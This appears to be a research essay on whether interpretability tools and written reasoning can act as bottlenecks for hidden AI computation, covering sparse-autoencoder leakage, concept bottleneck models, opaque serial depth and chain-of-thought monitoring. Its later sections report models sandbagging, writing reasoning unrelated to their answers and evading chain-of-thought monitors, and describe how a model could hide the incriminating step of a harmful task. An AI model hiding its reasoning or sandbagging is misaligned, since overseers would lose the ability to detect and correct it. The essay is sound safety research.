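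Some features may not have a fixed meaning. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than a tenth of tokens. Some tracked the position in a sentence or how uncertain the next token was. Others seemed to stand for whatever the current text was about, so a single label for one of them would be wrong in almost every text. For example, one pair of features distinguished casino facts from looking for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the researchers strengthened such features, a language model judging the result could usually match it to examples from the same passage, but it found most results unclear when given examples from other passages.

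Even a feature with a stable meaning is easy to mislabel. In their study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5" when it detected a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. They could correct the label because they could test every pair of two-digit numbers, but nobody can test every kind of refusal.

Features with more readable labels can also leave more of the activations unexplained. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained an autoencoder on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation. In a 14-turn chat where a model went from refusing to complying to repeating itself, they traced the repetition to a feature for jailbreak attempts. An ordinary autoencoder had no such feature, and its graph led instead to features for "chemical compound names" and "JSON". But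 on individual tokens, the turn-averaged autoencoder's squared error was 1.8 times the squared length of the activations, so a reconstruction of all zeros would have been closer.

### Information in the exact values

Even if every feature has a correct label and the error is zero, a reader who sees only the list of active labels may miss most of the information the features can carry.

If 64 of a dictionary's 16,384 features are active at a token, the choice of which 64 can carry log₂ C(16384, 64) ≈ 600 bits. If the software stores each active feature's strength in 8 bits, the strengths can carry another 64 × 8 = 512 bits. A list of labels conveys none of those 512 bits, which would be enough to specify about 33 tokens of text.

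The list may not convey all of the first 600 bits either, because large dictionaries often split one idea among many features. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku output "during" and found many, each active in only some of the contexts where the model outputs the word. If every label in the example covers sixteen features, and the 64 active features all have different labels, the list omits the 4 bits per label needed to identify which of the sixteen is active, or 256 bits in total.

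These figures describe capacity and are not evidence that any model uses it. Many of the possible combinations would never occur, and a hidden message matters only if later layers can extract it. Sparse features reduce the capacity. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) compares 1,405 bits per token for one autoencoder's features with 5,376 for a GPT-2 activation at the same precision. But 1,405 bits is still far more than a person can take in from a list of short descriptions.

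A feature's meaning can also depend on how strongly it is active. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature that is strongly active on documentation inside Python code but weakly active in many unrelated contexts. In their work on weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues argue that a full explanation has to account for a feature's strength or show that the strength doesn't matter. They designed a test of whether it matters, using a step function that restricts each node to one low and one high value. For the refund agent's anger variable, the step function would map 0.80 and 0.81 to the same value.

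Rounding the values in a description doesn't remove the information from the model. If the anger feature has a strength of 0.81 and an auditor records 0.80, the missing 0.01 becomes part of the error term, and any information it carries now bypasses the description instead of leaking through it. The test works only if researchers run the model on the rounded values and discard the difference.

Quirke and colleagues did something close to this by training transcoders whose features can only be 0 or 1. Substituting these transcoders into SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, raised the loss more than substituting ordinary ones. The average feature became easier to interpret, but some new features were active on more than half of all tokens and made no sense to a reader. When the researchers weighted features by how often they were active, the binary transcoders were slightly less interpretable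 than ordinary ones. They suspect that training moved the information from weak activations into these frequently active features.

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Its autoencoder uses a two-valued code and a training objective that discourages constantly active features. It reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary autoencoders did and had fewer constantly active features. But comparing reconstruction quality can miss a small difference that has a large effect on the output.

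Both of these experiments train a new dictionary, so they show how well a coarse code can work but don't test whether a model responds to the exact strengths in an existing one. *SPARLING* (2023) rounds the values in networks that are already trained, though these are small and don't process language. Sorting the nonzero activations into 16 levels kept accuracy within about 0.1%, and precision mattered less when fewer units were active. If 16 levels were also enough for the 64 features in the example, their strengths could still carry 256 bits.

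## Language models trained with a concept bottleneck

Researchers fit sparse autoencoders and transcoders to trained models, which were not trained to use the features these tools find. A developer can instead choose the labelled variables before training and build a model that must compute its predictions from them.

### The original design and its leak

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues proposed this for image classifiers in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their model works in two stages:

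c = g(x)

y = f(c)

The encoder g turns an image x into scores for concepts that people have named, such as "black wings" or "medium-sized". The predictor f then infers the species from those scores alone. Training needs images labelled with both concepts and species, and it penalises mistakes about either. A user can replace a wrong score with the true value, and f then makes a new prediction.

Because f receives only the scores, this design rules out a bypass but not leakage. How much leaks depends on the form of the scores. A *hard* concept bottleneck gives f only a 0 or 1 for each concept, while a *soft* one gives it a probability, such as 0.80 for "black wings".

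In 2021, two groups showed that accurate concept scores can still carry extra information. Margeloiu and colleagues, according to Espinosa Zarlenga, found that an encoder can score a concept correctly while relying on unrelated parts of the image. Mahinpei and colleagues found that soft scores can let f use information about other concepts or about the answer.

This can happen when developers train g and f together. Suppose the score for "black wings" is 0.80 on most black-winged birds, and training moves it to 0.79 whenever the bird is a raven. The penalty for the concept score rises by only about 0.01, and f can use the 0.79 to identify ravens reliably. Training f separately on the true labels removes the incentive, because f never learns to associate 0.79 with ravens.

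Researchers distinguish these forms of leakage:

- *Leakage between concepts* occurs when one concept's score carries more information about another concept than its true label does. Birds with black wings often have black tails, so the true labels already share some information, and only the excess counts.
- *Leakage about the task* is extra information about the answer, as in the raven example.
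- A *side channel* is a set of unlabelled values that f receives alongside the concepts. It is a bypass that the developer adds on purpose, usually to improve accuracy.

### Retraining on shuffled labels

The mutual information carried by continuous scores is hard to estimate, so some tests measure accuracy instead. One test gives each training image the concept labels of another image, chosen at random, and retrains the model. The labels still occur in their usual combinations but no longer describe the image. If the predictions depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance.

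Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran this test on small photographs from 100 classes, using 892 concepts. Chance is 1%.

| Model | Accuracy with true labels | Accuracy with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 62.0% | 1.0% |
| Latent class (hard, with related concepts modelled together) | 65.5% | 1.0% |
| Stochastic (0 or 1, drawn from correlated scores) | 64.3% | 5.0% |
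| Label-free (continuous scores, labels from an image-text model) | 64.8% | 65.3% |

The label-free model did just as well when its concept labels were meaningless, so its accuracy can't have depended on them. Park also set 50 randomly chosen concepts to their true values by hand. This raised the hard model's accuracy from 62.0% to 64.0% but lowered the label-free model's from 64.8% to 61.2%, probably because the corrections overwrote information that the label-free model's predictor was using.

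The results for the hard models are good evidence that a bottleneck can work without much leakage. But the test retrains the model, so it measures whether a training method tends to produce leakage, not what a particular finished model contains. It also relies on overall accuracy, which a rare secret signal wouldn't change.

### Steerling-8B and its concept library

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model built by the company Guide Labs. The model starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in over many steps before moving on to the next block.

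No suitable list of concepts existed for general text, so the team made one:

1. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages.
2. A language model tagged each passage with its topic, tone, purpose and so on, producing about 500 million tags.
3. The team grouped and filtered the tags into just over 33,000 concepts, each with a name and a description.
4. A smaller model learned to assign these concepts to passages, and then labelled the whole training set of more than a trillion tokens.

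These labels indicate that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not where. During training, the model gives each concept a probability at each masked token, and the loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once. If a passage has two masked tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the loss uses 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. When the concept is present, a high enough probability at one token makes the loss low, so the loss does little to make the probability correct at any particular token.

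The *concept module* sits between the last transformer layer and the matrix that produces the logits. It splits the final state h at each position into three vectors:

h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is the sum of the *known* concepts' directions, each multiplied by how active the concept is, and û is the same sum for the *unknown* concepts. The *residual* ε is whatever k̂ and û leave out. The model has about 100,000 unknown concepts, three times as many as known ones, and learns them without labels. Training pushes them to represent whatever the known concepts miss. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active at any position.

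The logits are a linear function of h, so the logit for any token y splits in the same way:

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

W_y is the row of the final matrix for token y. The first term splits further into one number per known concept, and each number is the exact amount that a concept such as "formal tone" added to the logit of token y.

This decomposition is exact only because ε is defined as h − k̂ − û. Like the error terms in a local replacement model, ε makes the sum equal h whether or not the concept directions mean anything. In normal use, the final matrix therefore receives the same vector h as it would without the module. The concepts matter because training penalises a large remainder and randomly drops some of ε, so that the model learns not to rely on it.

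### How much goes through the concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure this with *concept contribution*. They add the absolute values of the three terms in a token's logit and calculate the share that comes from the known and unknown terms together. This share rose from 62% to 85% over pretraining.

| | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
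| Overlap between known and unknown concepts (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Match between concepts' names and the words they promote (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The contribution figure combines known and unknown concepts, which is a serious problem for a bottleneck argument. Nobody chose or named the unknown concepts before training, so they belong to the opaque part unless someone interprets them afterwards. A contribution of 89.3% therefore means that at most 89.3% passes through labelled concepts.

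Even a high share can leave the decision to the rest. Suppose the refund agent is choosing between two actions, with these contributions in logits:

| Action | Known | Unknown | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue refund | 9 | 9 | 2.5 | 20.5 |
| Refuse | 12 | 8 | 0 | 20 |

The concept contribution for "issue refund" is 18/20.5, or about 88%, which is close to Steerling-8B's average. But someone who read only the known concepts would expect the agent to refuse, by a margin of 3 logits, when it actually issues the refund.

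Dropping the residual ε should fix part of this. Madsen and colleagues tried it in a 1-billion-parameter model, which raised concept contribution to 100% by construction. But the model's capability fell enough that they kept the residual in Steerling-8B, so ε contains something the model needed in order to predict text well. Even without ε, all of the logit could still come from unknown concepts, much as a graph of uninterpreted neurons can have perfect coverage.

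Larger models may depend less on the residual. The team trained smaller versions across a thousandfold range of compute, and concept contribution rose with scale. It is unclear how far it will rise. A curve based on compute alone has a ceiling of 100% and predicted 91.5% for Steerling-8B. A curve based on parameters and training tokens separately fitted the small models better, but it levels off at about 86% and predicted 84.4%. The actual figure was 87.6% after mid-training. Mid-training also dropped ε more often than pretraining had, so this figure isn't a clean test of either curve.

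The loss in capability looks modest so far. Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. The module also takes up a smaller share of the parameters in larger models, falling from 89% in a 10-million-parameter model to about 4% in Steerling-8B, because the concept library stays the same size while the rest of the model grows. This is encouraging for the general approach, but the benchmark scores come from a model that keeps its residual and its unknown concepts.

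### Later tokens read states that skip the module

The concept module's output goes only to the final matrix. Attention happens earlier, in the transformer layers, which Madsen and colleagues call the backbone. When Steerling-8B finishes a block of text, it stores the backbone's keys and values, the vectors that attention heads use to find and copy information. Later blocks attend to these stored vectors, so they read states that never passed through the concept module. The same is true within a block, where positions attend to one another in both directions.

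The model's choice of each token still has to go through the module. If every concept had a correct label and there were no residual, the module would be a causal bottleneck for each individual choice, but not for the computation that connects a series of choices.

Suppose a customer writes from account 7391, and the refund agent begins with a polite greeting. The backbone can work out "approve this request" at the same positions where it produces the greeting. The concept readings there might list politeness and customer service, because they cover only what contributes to the greeting's words. Fifty tokens later, an attention head copies the instruction to the position where the agent writes "approved". The module may then show a concept for approving refunds, but only as the agent writes the decision, and without any sign of the account number that caused it.

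The backbone computes its stored states from the text so far, so they can't preserve hidden information unrelated to the text, but they can hold intermediate results that aren't visible in the text or the concepts. Someone could look for such results by applying the concept module to earlier positions, but its training losses cover only masked tokens, so it hasn't been trained to describe positions whose words are already filled in.

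For multi-step behaviour, then, Steerling-8B is like the server agent, whose supervisor could check each step but not the planner that produced the steps.

### Causal and semantic faithfulness

Madsen and colleagues define *inherent interpretability* as a guarantee about particular explanations, and they don't claim that the whole model is understandable. They divide the conditions for this guarantee into two groups.

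*Causal faithfulness* requires the variable inside the model to be part of the computation that produces the output, and the explanation to predict what happens when someone changes that variable. The change also has to be of a kind that occurred in training, since the model's response to a completely unfamiliar state may mean little.

*Semantic faithfulness* concerns what people read. The description must be accurate, the variables the explanation covers must account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the remainder must be reported.

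Their example is a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. We can calculate from the model's arithmetic exactly how much this variable added to a logit, and correctly predict the effect of removing it, so the explanation is causally faithful. It isn't semantically faithful, because a reader who sees "sports" doesn't know that the variable also encodes gender.

The exact decomposition supports only the causal half, and only for changes made inside the module. Changing the model's behaviour through the backbone was harder. When the team steered the pretrained model by adding a concept's direction to the backbone at several layers, about a third of concepts never became active at any strength. The team then trained the model to respond to such changes. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score for expressing the intended concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and text quality rose from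 0.97 to 1.06.

Semantic faithfulness has weaker support. A language model rated how well the concepts' names matched the words they promoted, but a concept could promote all the right words and still carry other information. The training gave some protection against this leakage. During pretraining, the team often replaced the predicted known concepts with their true labels, because relying on the predictions lets the language-modelling loss push extra information into them. But the team reduced this replacement from every time to half the time, and then to zero during mid-training. By the end, Steerling-8B was training on the task with its own continuous concept scores, the kind of setup in which researchers first found leakage, although a separate loss still kept the scores close to their labels.

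The penalty on overlap doesn't solve this. It reduces linear dependence between the known and unknown vectors but can leave nonlinear dependence, and it doesn't test whether "sports" also carries information about gender.

Retraining on shuffled labels would be a useful test, perhaps on one of the smaller models to save computation. The test would have to measure performance with the unknown concepts and the residual removed. Otherwise the model could predict well through them, and the result would show nothing about the labelled concepts.

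### Does useful leakage help a safety argument?

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the case for leakage on photographs of 200 bird species, deliberately keeping only 22 of the original 112 concepts. A model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A *hybrid* model, which also had a side channel of 500 unlabelled values, identified 73.3%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well.

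Side channels can make corrections useless, because the predictor may learn to ignore the concepts. To prevent this, the hybrid model's training included an extra loss that penalised mistakes about the species when all the concept scores were replaced with their true values. The model then responded well to corrections. For a typical species, 4.3 of the five largest weights were on the same concepts as in the model without leakage. The overlap was 4.5 between two models without leakage that differed only in their random starting points, and 2.0 between the model without leakage and a hybrid trained without the extra loss.

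Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if the unlabelled part carries essentially all the information about the answer that the concepts lack, and if information about each concept stays in the part that changes when a user corrects that concept.

The condition on corrections helps with control. If information about whether a customer has asked for a refund stays in one known place, setting that variable to "no" should have the expected effect. The other condition works against a bottleneck argument, because it requires a bypass wide enough to carry any relevant information that has no label. A bypass that can carry information about unlisted feathers to the predictor could also carry information about account 7391 to a refund agent.

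The similarity in weights doesn't remove this worry. If five concepts have weights of 2 and 500 unlabelled values have weights of 0.1, the largest weights are all on concepts. But if every value is 1, the concepts contribute 10 in total and the unlabelled values contribute 50.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts some safety concerns about leakage as legitimate, including the concern that models may exploit misleading correlations, and doesn't try to rebut them. So the defence gives no reason to think that reading the concepts limits what the model can do.

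Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to make side channels respond to corrections. Their model learns how concepts and unlabelled values vary together. If a concept's logit has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with an unlabelled value, correcting the logit from −1 to 2 raises the expected unlabelled value by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. This should stop the side channel from contradicting a correction, but correcting a concept then also changes the opaque part. To measure the bypass, an auditor therefore has to turn this feature off and change the unlabelled values while holding the concepts fixed.

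Putting unlabelled information in a separate channel still has a safety advantage over putting it in the decimals of a concept score, because developers can measure and limit that channel. In Steerling-8B, they could cap the combined contribution of û and ε to each logit at 0.5 in either direction. These two terms could then change the difference between two actions' logits by at most 1. With the earlier margin of 4 logits for the safe action, the probability of the harmful one would be at most 0.047. The cap would probably make the model much worse at predicting text, since dropping ε alone already made it noticeably worse. It also wouldn't limit how the backbone sets the known concepts.

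## Written reasoning as the bottleneck

Steerling-8B's concept module covers the choice of each token, but not what the backbone carries from one token to the next. Ordinary transformers have the same gap, but a calculation with enough steps can't continue from one token to the next unless the model writes down an intermediate result, normally in words that people can read.

### Why late results have to go through the text

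An attention head in layer 20 can read the activations that enter layer 20 at earlier positions, but not the activations at those positions after layer 50. Within a forward pass, a result computed in a late layer therefore can't reach an earlier layer.

Suppose a 60-layer model computes an intermediate result in layer 50. Later positions can copy it from layer 51 onwards, which leaves ten layers to use it. Writing more tokens doesn't help unless they state the result, because every copy made inside the network arrives at layer 51 or above. Once the result is written as a token, it becomes part of the input and the model can use it from layer 1. If a calculation needs 200 consecutive steps, at one layer per step, the model needs at least four forward passes and has to write something down at least three times. Each token carries only about 16 bits, a tiny fraction of what the residual stream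 can hold.

This makes the text a bottleneck for long chains of steps, but not for information in general. As in Steerling-8B, later tokens attend to the stored keys and values of earlier ones, so the refund agent can reuse a decision that it never wrote down. Patching the stored values while keeping every written token the same could change the agent's decision, so the text isn't a cut set.

The second step of the bottleneck argument therefore has to be weaker here. It can establish only that the opaque part gets a limited number of steps in a row before something has to appear in the text, not that the opaque part acts only through the text.

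### What filler tokens add

Filler tokens are meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, that come between a question and its answer. In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small transformers to use dots to solve problems that they couldn't solve by answering immediately. One task was to decide whether any three numbers in a list satisfy a simple sum. A list of 14 numbers has 364 sets of three, and a model can check different sets at different dots and then combine the results.

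The dots let the model do more computation in parallel, but they don't add sequential steps. If a model always writes 100 dots before it answers, the software can add them to the prompt and process everything in a single forward pass instead of generating them one at a time. The dots contain no intermediate results, so they can't carry any back to layer 1.

Parallel work can sometimes replace steps, though. Suppose the refund agent has to find a customer's country and then look up that country's refund rule. With enough positions, it could look up every country's rule while finding the customer's country, and then pick the one that matches. But the number of combinations to prepare grows quickly with the length of the chain. A chain of five choices with ten options each has 100,000 combinations.

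More recent measurements suggest that large models do benefit from this. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* cites Greenblatt (2025), who found that filler tokens improved recent models' maths without a chain of thought, and Gould and colleagues (2026), who found models completing longer tasks without one. These improvements are consistent with the limit on serial steps, because many maths problems leave room for parallel work. To contradict the limit, a model would have to solve, in a single pass, a task that provably needs more serial steps than one pass can hold. But the results show that models can improve while the limit stays fixed, which affects how reassuring the limit is.

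### Measuring opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a rough way to measure the limit, because it isn't clear what counts as a layer. Normalisation might be a separate layer, and attention involves several operations in a row. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a more exact measure based on circuits. A circuit breaks a calculation into small operations called gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path.

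Adding many numbers takes little depth, because the circuit can add separate pairs at the same time, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. Adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* levels of addition, rounded up, so four numbers take two levels and 1,000 numbers take ten.

The example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output neuron does the same without the ReLU.

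| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer (one input) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

The four neurons in a layer compute at the same time, so a layer with 4,000 neurons would itself be no deeper, although the next layer would have more numbers to add.

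Many different circuits can compute the same function, so the formal definition takes the shallowest one:

Depth(f) = the minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

The circuits need a size limit because otherwise an enormous lookup table of the answers to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit, though it would hardly be a fair description of the network. Nobody can find the true minimum depth for a large model, but any circuit within the size limit that computes the function gives an upper bound. A bottleneck argument needs an upper bound because it aims to limit how long hidden reasoning can be.

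To find the *opaque* serial depth, a researcher marks the values that people can read, such as the prompt and each written token, and takes the greatest depth between any readable value and the readable values that feed into it. In an ordinary language model, this is the depth of one forward pass at the longest text the model accepts, no matter how many tokens the model writes.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models by hand, where T is the number of tokens in the text:

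| Model | Layers | Formula | Bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length matters even less. For the 1B model, going from 1,024 tokens to 32,768 raises the bound on serial depth from 4,450 to 4,490. Filler tokens therefore add almost no serial depth, because each doubling of the text adds 8 gates.

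A depth of 4,490 includes steps that a person wouldn't call reasoning. In a typical layer of the 1B model, for example, normalisation accounts for 82 of the layer's depth of 169. The measure is therefore better for comparing architectures than for estimating how long a chain of reasoning can be.

### Recurrence and latent reasoning

The same method gives growth rates for other designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the number of dimensions in an activation, T the number of tokens, and K the number of unreadable reasoning steps. The O notation leaves out constant factors.

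| Architecture | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer with readable text | O(L(log T + log D)) |
| Recurrent network | O((L + T) log D) |
| Latent reasoning | O(L K (log T + log D)) |
| Opaque memory that persists between uses | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

A recurrent network updates an internal state at each token and passes it to the next token, so a hidden chain of steps can run along the whole text as well as up through the layers. This is why T appears outside the logarithm.

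In *latent reasoning*, the model feeds its final internal state back into its first layer instead of writing a token, as in COCONUT, a 2024 method. This creates a route from later layers to earlier ones that bypasses text, which an ordinary transformer lacks, and each extra reasoning step adds the depth of another forward pass.

Leaving out constants, with 60 layers, 8,192 dimensions and 131,072 tokens, the transformer's formula gives 60 × (17 + 13) = 1,800. The recurrent network's formula gives about 1.7 million, and latent reasoning with 10,000 steps gives 18 million. The gaps between these figures are so large that the missing constants hardly matter, though the figures aren't actual depths.

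Some recurrent designs are shallower. Redwood Research points out that Mamba, an alternative to attention, normally runs one token at a time, but can be computed in an equivalent parallel way with only a logarithmic increase in depth. Because the definition uses the shallowest circuit, Mamba counts as only moderately deeper than a similar transformer.

The last row of the table covers an agent that saves memories between tasks. Saving written notes leaves its opaque depth unchanged. If it instead saves activation vectors, and repeatedly reads them, processes them and saves new ones, there is no fixed limit on how much hidden computation can go into a single memory.

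### Redwood Research's rule and formula

All of these results depend on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't give a precise cutoff, but they suggest two ways to decide. One is to ask whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone. The other is to examine how training shaped the output, since a model that learned to imitate human writing should use words roughly as people do.

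The permissive rule from Sheffield and colleagues supplies one, and is part of Redwood Research's version of the measure. The rule depends on how the model learned to produce the text and on whether its tokens still serve as text. It also excludes any output that *backpropagation* passes through during training. Backpropagation works backwards from a result to find small changes that would have improved it. In ordinary training it stops at each written token, because picking one token from a list isn't gradual. If it could pass through, training could reshape the output into whatever was most useful to the next step, whether or not the words kept their meaning.

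The two groups disagree about some designs, such as one in which the model feeds back a blend of several likely tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count these blends as interpretable because they are still made of tokens and ordinary training produced them, but Redwood Research considers them opaque because a model never sees such blends when it learns from text. For a model that takes 1,000 reasoning steps, whether the blends count as interpretable changes the opaque depth about a thousandfold.

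For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives this rough formula, with each logarithm rounded up:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ dimensions + log₂ tokens + 17)

For 60 layers, 8,192 dimensions and 131,072 tokens, the logarithms are 13 and 17:

60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160

Most of this depth comes from long sums. Each layer does four sums in a row, each over roughly as many numbers as the stream has dimensions, which gives the 4 × 13. Attention also adds up contributions from every token, which gives the first 17. The other 17 covers smaller operations, including a sum within each attention head. Doubling the number of tokens adds only 60 to the total, while running the same 60 layers twice before each token, as a *looped transformer* does, roughly doubles the total to 10,320.

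Figures from the two versions aren't directly comparable. For Gemma 3 1B, Redwood Research's more careful calculation gives 1,954, less than half of the 4,490 above. It is lower because a gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so several small operations can share one gate.

Redwood Research also found that depth has grown slowly. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. In open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the parameters active at each token, so a model with sixteen times as many active parameters has about twice the depth. If training compute continues to grow as it has, depth would double every three to four years. Switching to latent reasoning could increase depth more in a single model than decades of growth at that rate.

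The measure can also overstate the danger. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a repeated normalisation procedure contributes 12,200 to the depth, although it works on only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned weights. Redwood Research acknowledges this flaw in its definition. The measure can understate the danger too, because the rule still counts text as readable after further training has made it illegible.

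### Tests of whether the text carries the reasoning

Some researchers have tested whether the text reveals a model's reasoning. They chose tasks that the model can do well only with a chain of thought, then checked whether it could succeed while hiding its reasoning from a monitor, usually another language model that reads the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two such studies from 2025, by Emmons and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues, and report that the models struggled to evade the monitor.

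Another test checks for leakage. In a concept bottleneck, a researcher can change a variable's exact value while keeping its label fixed. The equivalent for text is to paraphrase the reasoning, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. If the model then does much worse, it may have relied on something in the wording that a human reader wouldn't notice. But paraphrasing can also hurt performance for reasons unrelated to leakage, such as producing text unlike anything the model would write. In a 2025 study, Roger therefore lightly trained models on both the original and the paraphrased reasoning before comparing them.

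The results so far are mixed. Redwood Research cites one study in which rewording moderately reduced performance, partly because it removed expressions of doubt. It also cites Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, where training a base model on paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as training it on the original reasoning. This suggests most of the useful content was in the meaning.

Neither kind of test can rule out encoded reasoning, in which ordinary-looking text carries a second meaning for the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that transformers could in theory do this in ways a reader couldn't detect, and they expect that deliberate training would eventually produce it.

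### OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra

The best recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which compares Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One experiment directly tested whether written reasoning is a bottleneck. OpenAI gave each model a programming job and a secret maths problem, and asked it to hide the numerical answer in its code without a monitor noticing. Astra normally took between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve these problems, so it should have needed to write out its reasoning.

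Astra solved some of these problems, but a monitor that saw all of its reasoning and actions noticed every time. Sol often failed at the maths. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't do complex hidden reasoning inside unrelated text. The depth argument predicts this, but the monitor knew to look for an irrelevant maths problem. With real misbehaviour, a monitor usually wouldn't know what to look for.

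Results were much worse on tasks that need little or no written reasoning:

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens that obeyed an instruction about their form or content | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Deliberately wrong answers that a monitor caught from the chain of thought, when the model had instructions to avoid detection | nearly 100% | below 11% |
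| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

In an example of the first measurement, OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. The text was readable but had nothing to do with how Astra reached its answer.

The second row concerns *sandbagging*, which means doing badly on a test on purpose. Picking a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question takes few steps, so there is no reason to expect it to show up in the written reasoning. OpenAI says it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging by Astra.

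Astra was also harder to monitor when nobody asked it to hide anything. OpenAI scores monitors by combining the share of bad cases they catch with the share of innocent cases they clear. Monitors that read only the chain of thought scored lower for Astra at most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. Most, but not all, of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought. In one set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons it wrote down seemed unrelated to the change.

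Astra also wrote much less reasoning when it knew about the monitor. OpenAI instructed it to attack a decoy system and, in some runs, told it that a monitor was reading only its chain of thought. Some successful attacks in those runs contained no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack. This is reassuring for actions that look harmful in themselves, but such a monitor gives less protection in a case like the server agent's, where each action looks routine.

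The third row comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Astra's result is 8.6 times Sol's, though the institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Depth alone seems unlikely to explain the jump. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of its current models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Redwood Research thinks the models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so it considers a two- or threefold increase in depth possible.

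Training can also increase the number of tasks a model can do within the same depth bound, by teaching it to combine several written steps into one pass. Similarly, a person who has memorised the multiplication table can find 7 × 8 in one step instead of adding up eight sevens.

People disagree about how much Astra's architecture contributed to the loss of monitorability. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on these results, cites news reports that Astra processes the same text more than once before it writes a token, as a looped transformer does. OpenAI staff attributed the loss mainly to greater ability. The commentary argues that this is probably not the whole explanation, because the drop is larger than earlier trends would suggest. Outsiders can't settle this without more detail about the architecture.

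The commentary also disputes OpenAI's suggestion that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks a model can do without written reasoning. A model could write out the long, innocent-looking parts of a harmful task and do only the short incriminating part without writing it down. This objection seems right, because the maths test required the incriminating part to be long, and other tasks may not.

### DiffusionGemma's intermediate states

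DiffusionGemma's opaque depth depends on whether people can read its intermediate states, and *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* also tests whether they can. The model starts with a block of random tokens and revises all of them over up to 48 steps. Each step passes the next one the current tokens and, for each position, an average of token embeddings weighted by the model's probabilities. If the model gives "refund" a probability of 0.7 and "refuse" 0.3, the vector is 0.7 times the embedding of "refund" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "refuse".

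The Google DeepMind team tested whether the model needs anything in these vectors beyond a few likely tokens. At every step and position, they left probabilities above 0.03 unchanged and spread the rest evenly over all the other tokens. The model did as well as before on tests of programming, maths and science. Keeping the eight most likely tokens instead also worked.

The team then compared the remaining tokens with the final text. With the 0.03 cutoff, more than 85% matched or resembled a word at the same position or within ten positions, even in the first steps. With the eight most likely tokens, many had no clear connection to the text. These are probably noise, but the team says it can't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning.

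This is a good test of which tokens matter, and it is close to what a bottleneck argument requires because the model ran on the restricted vectors. However, information could still leak through the exact probabilities of the kept tokens, since a later step could respond to the difference between 0.70 and 0.71. Rounding those probabilities and rerunning the benchmarks would show whether the model's performance depends on such small differences.

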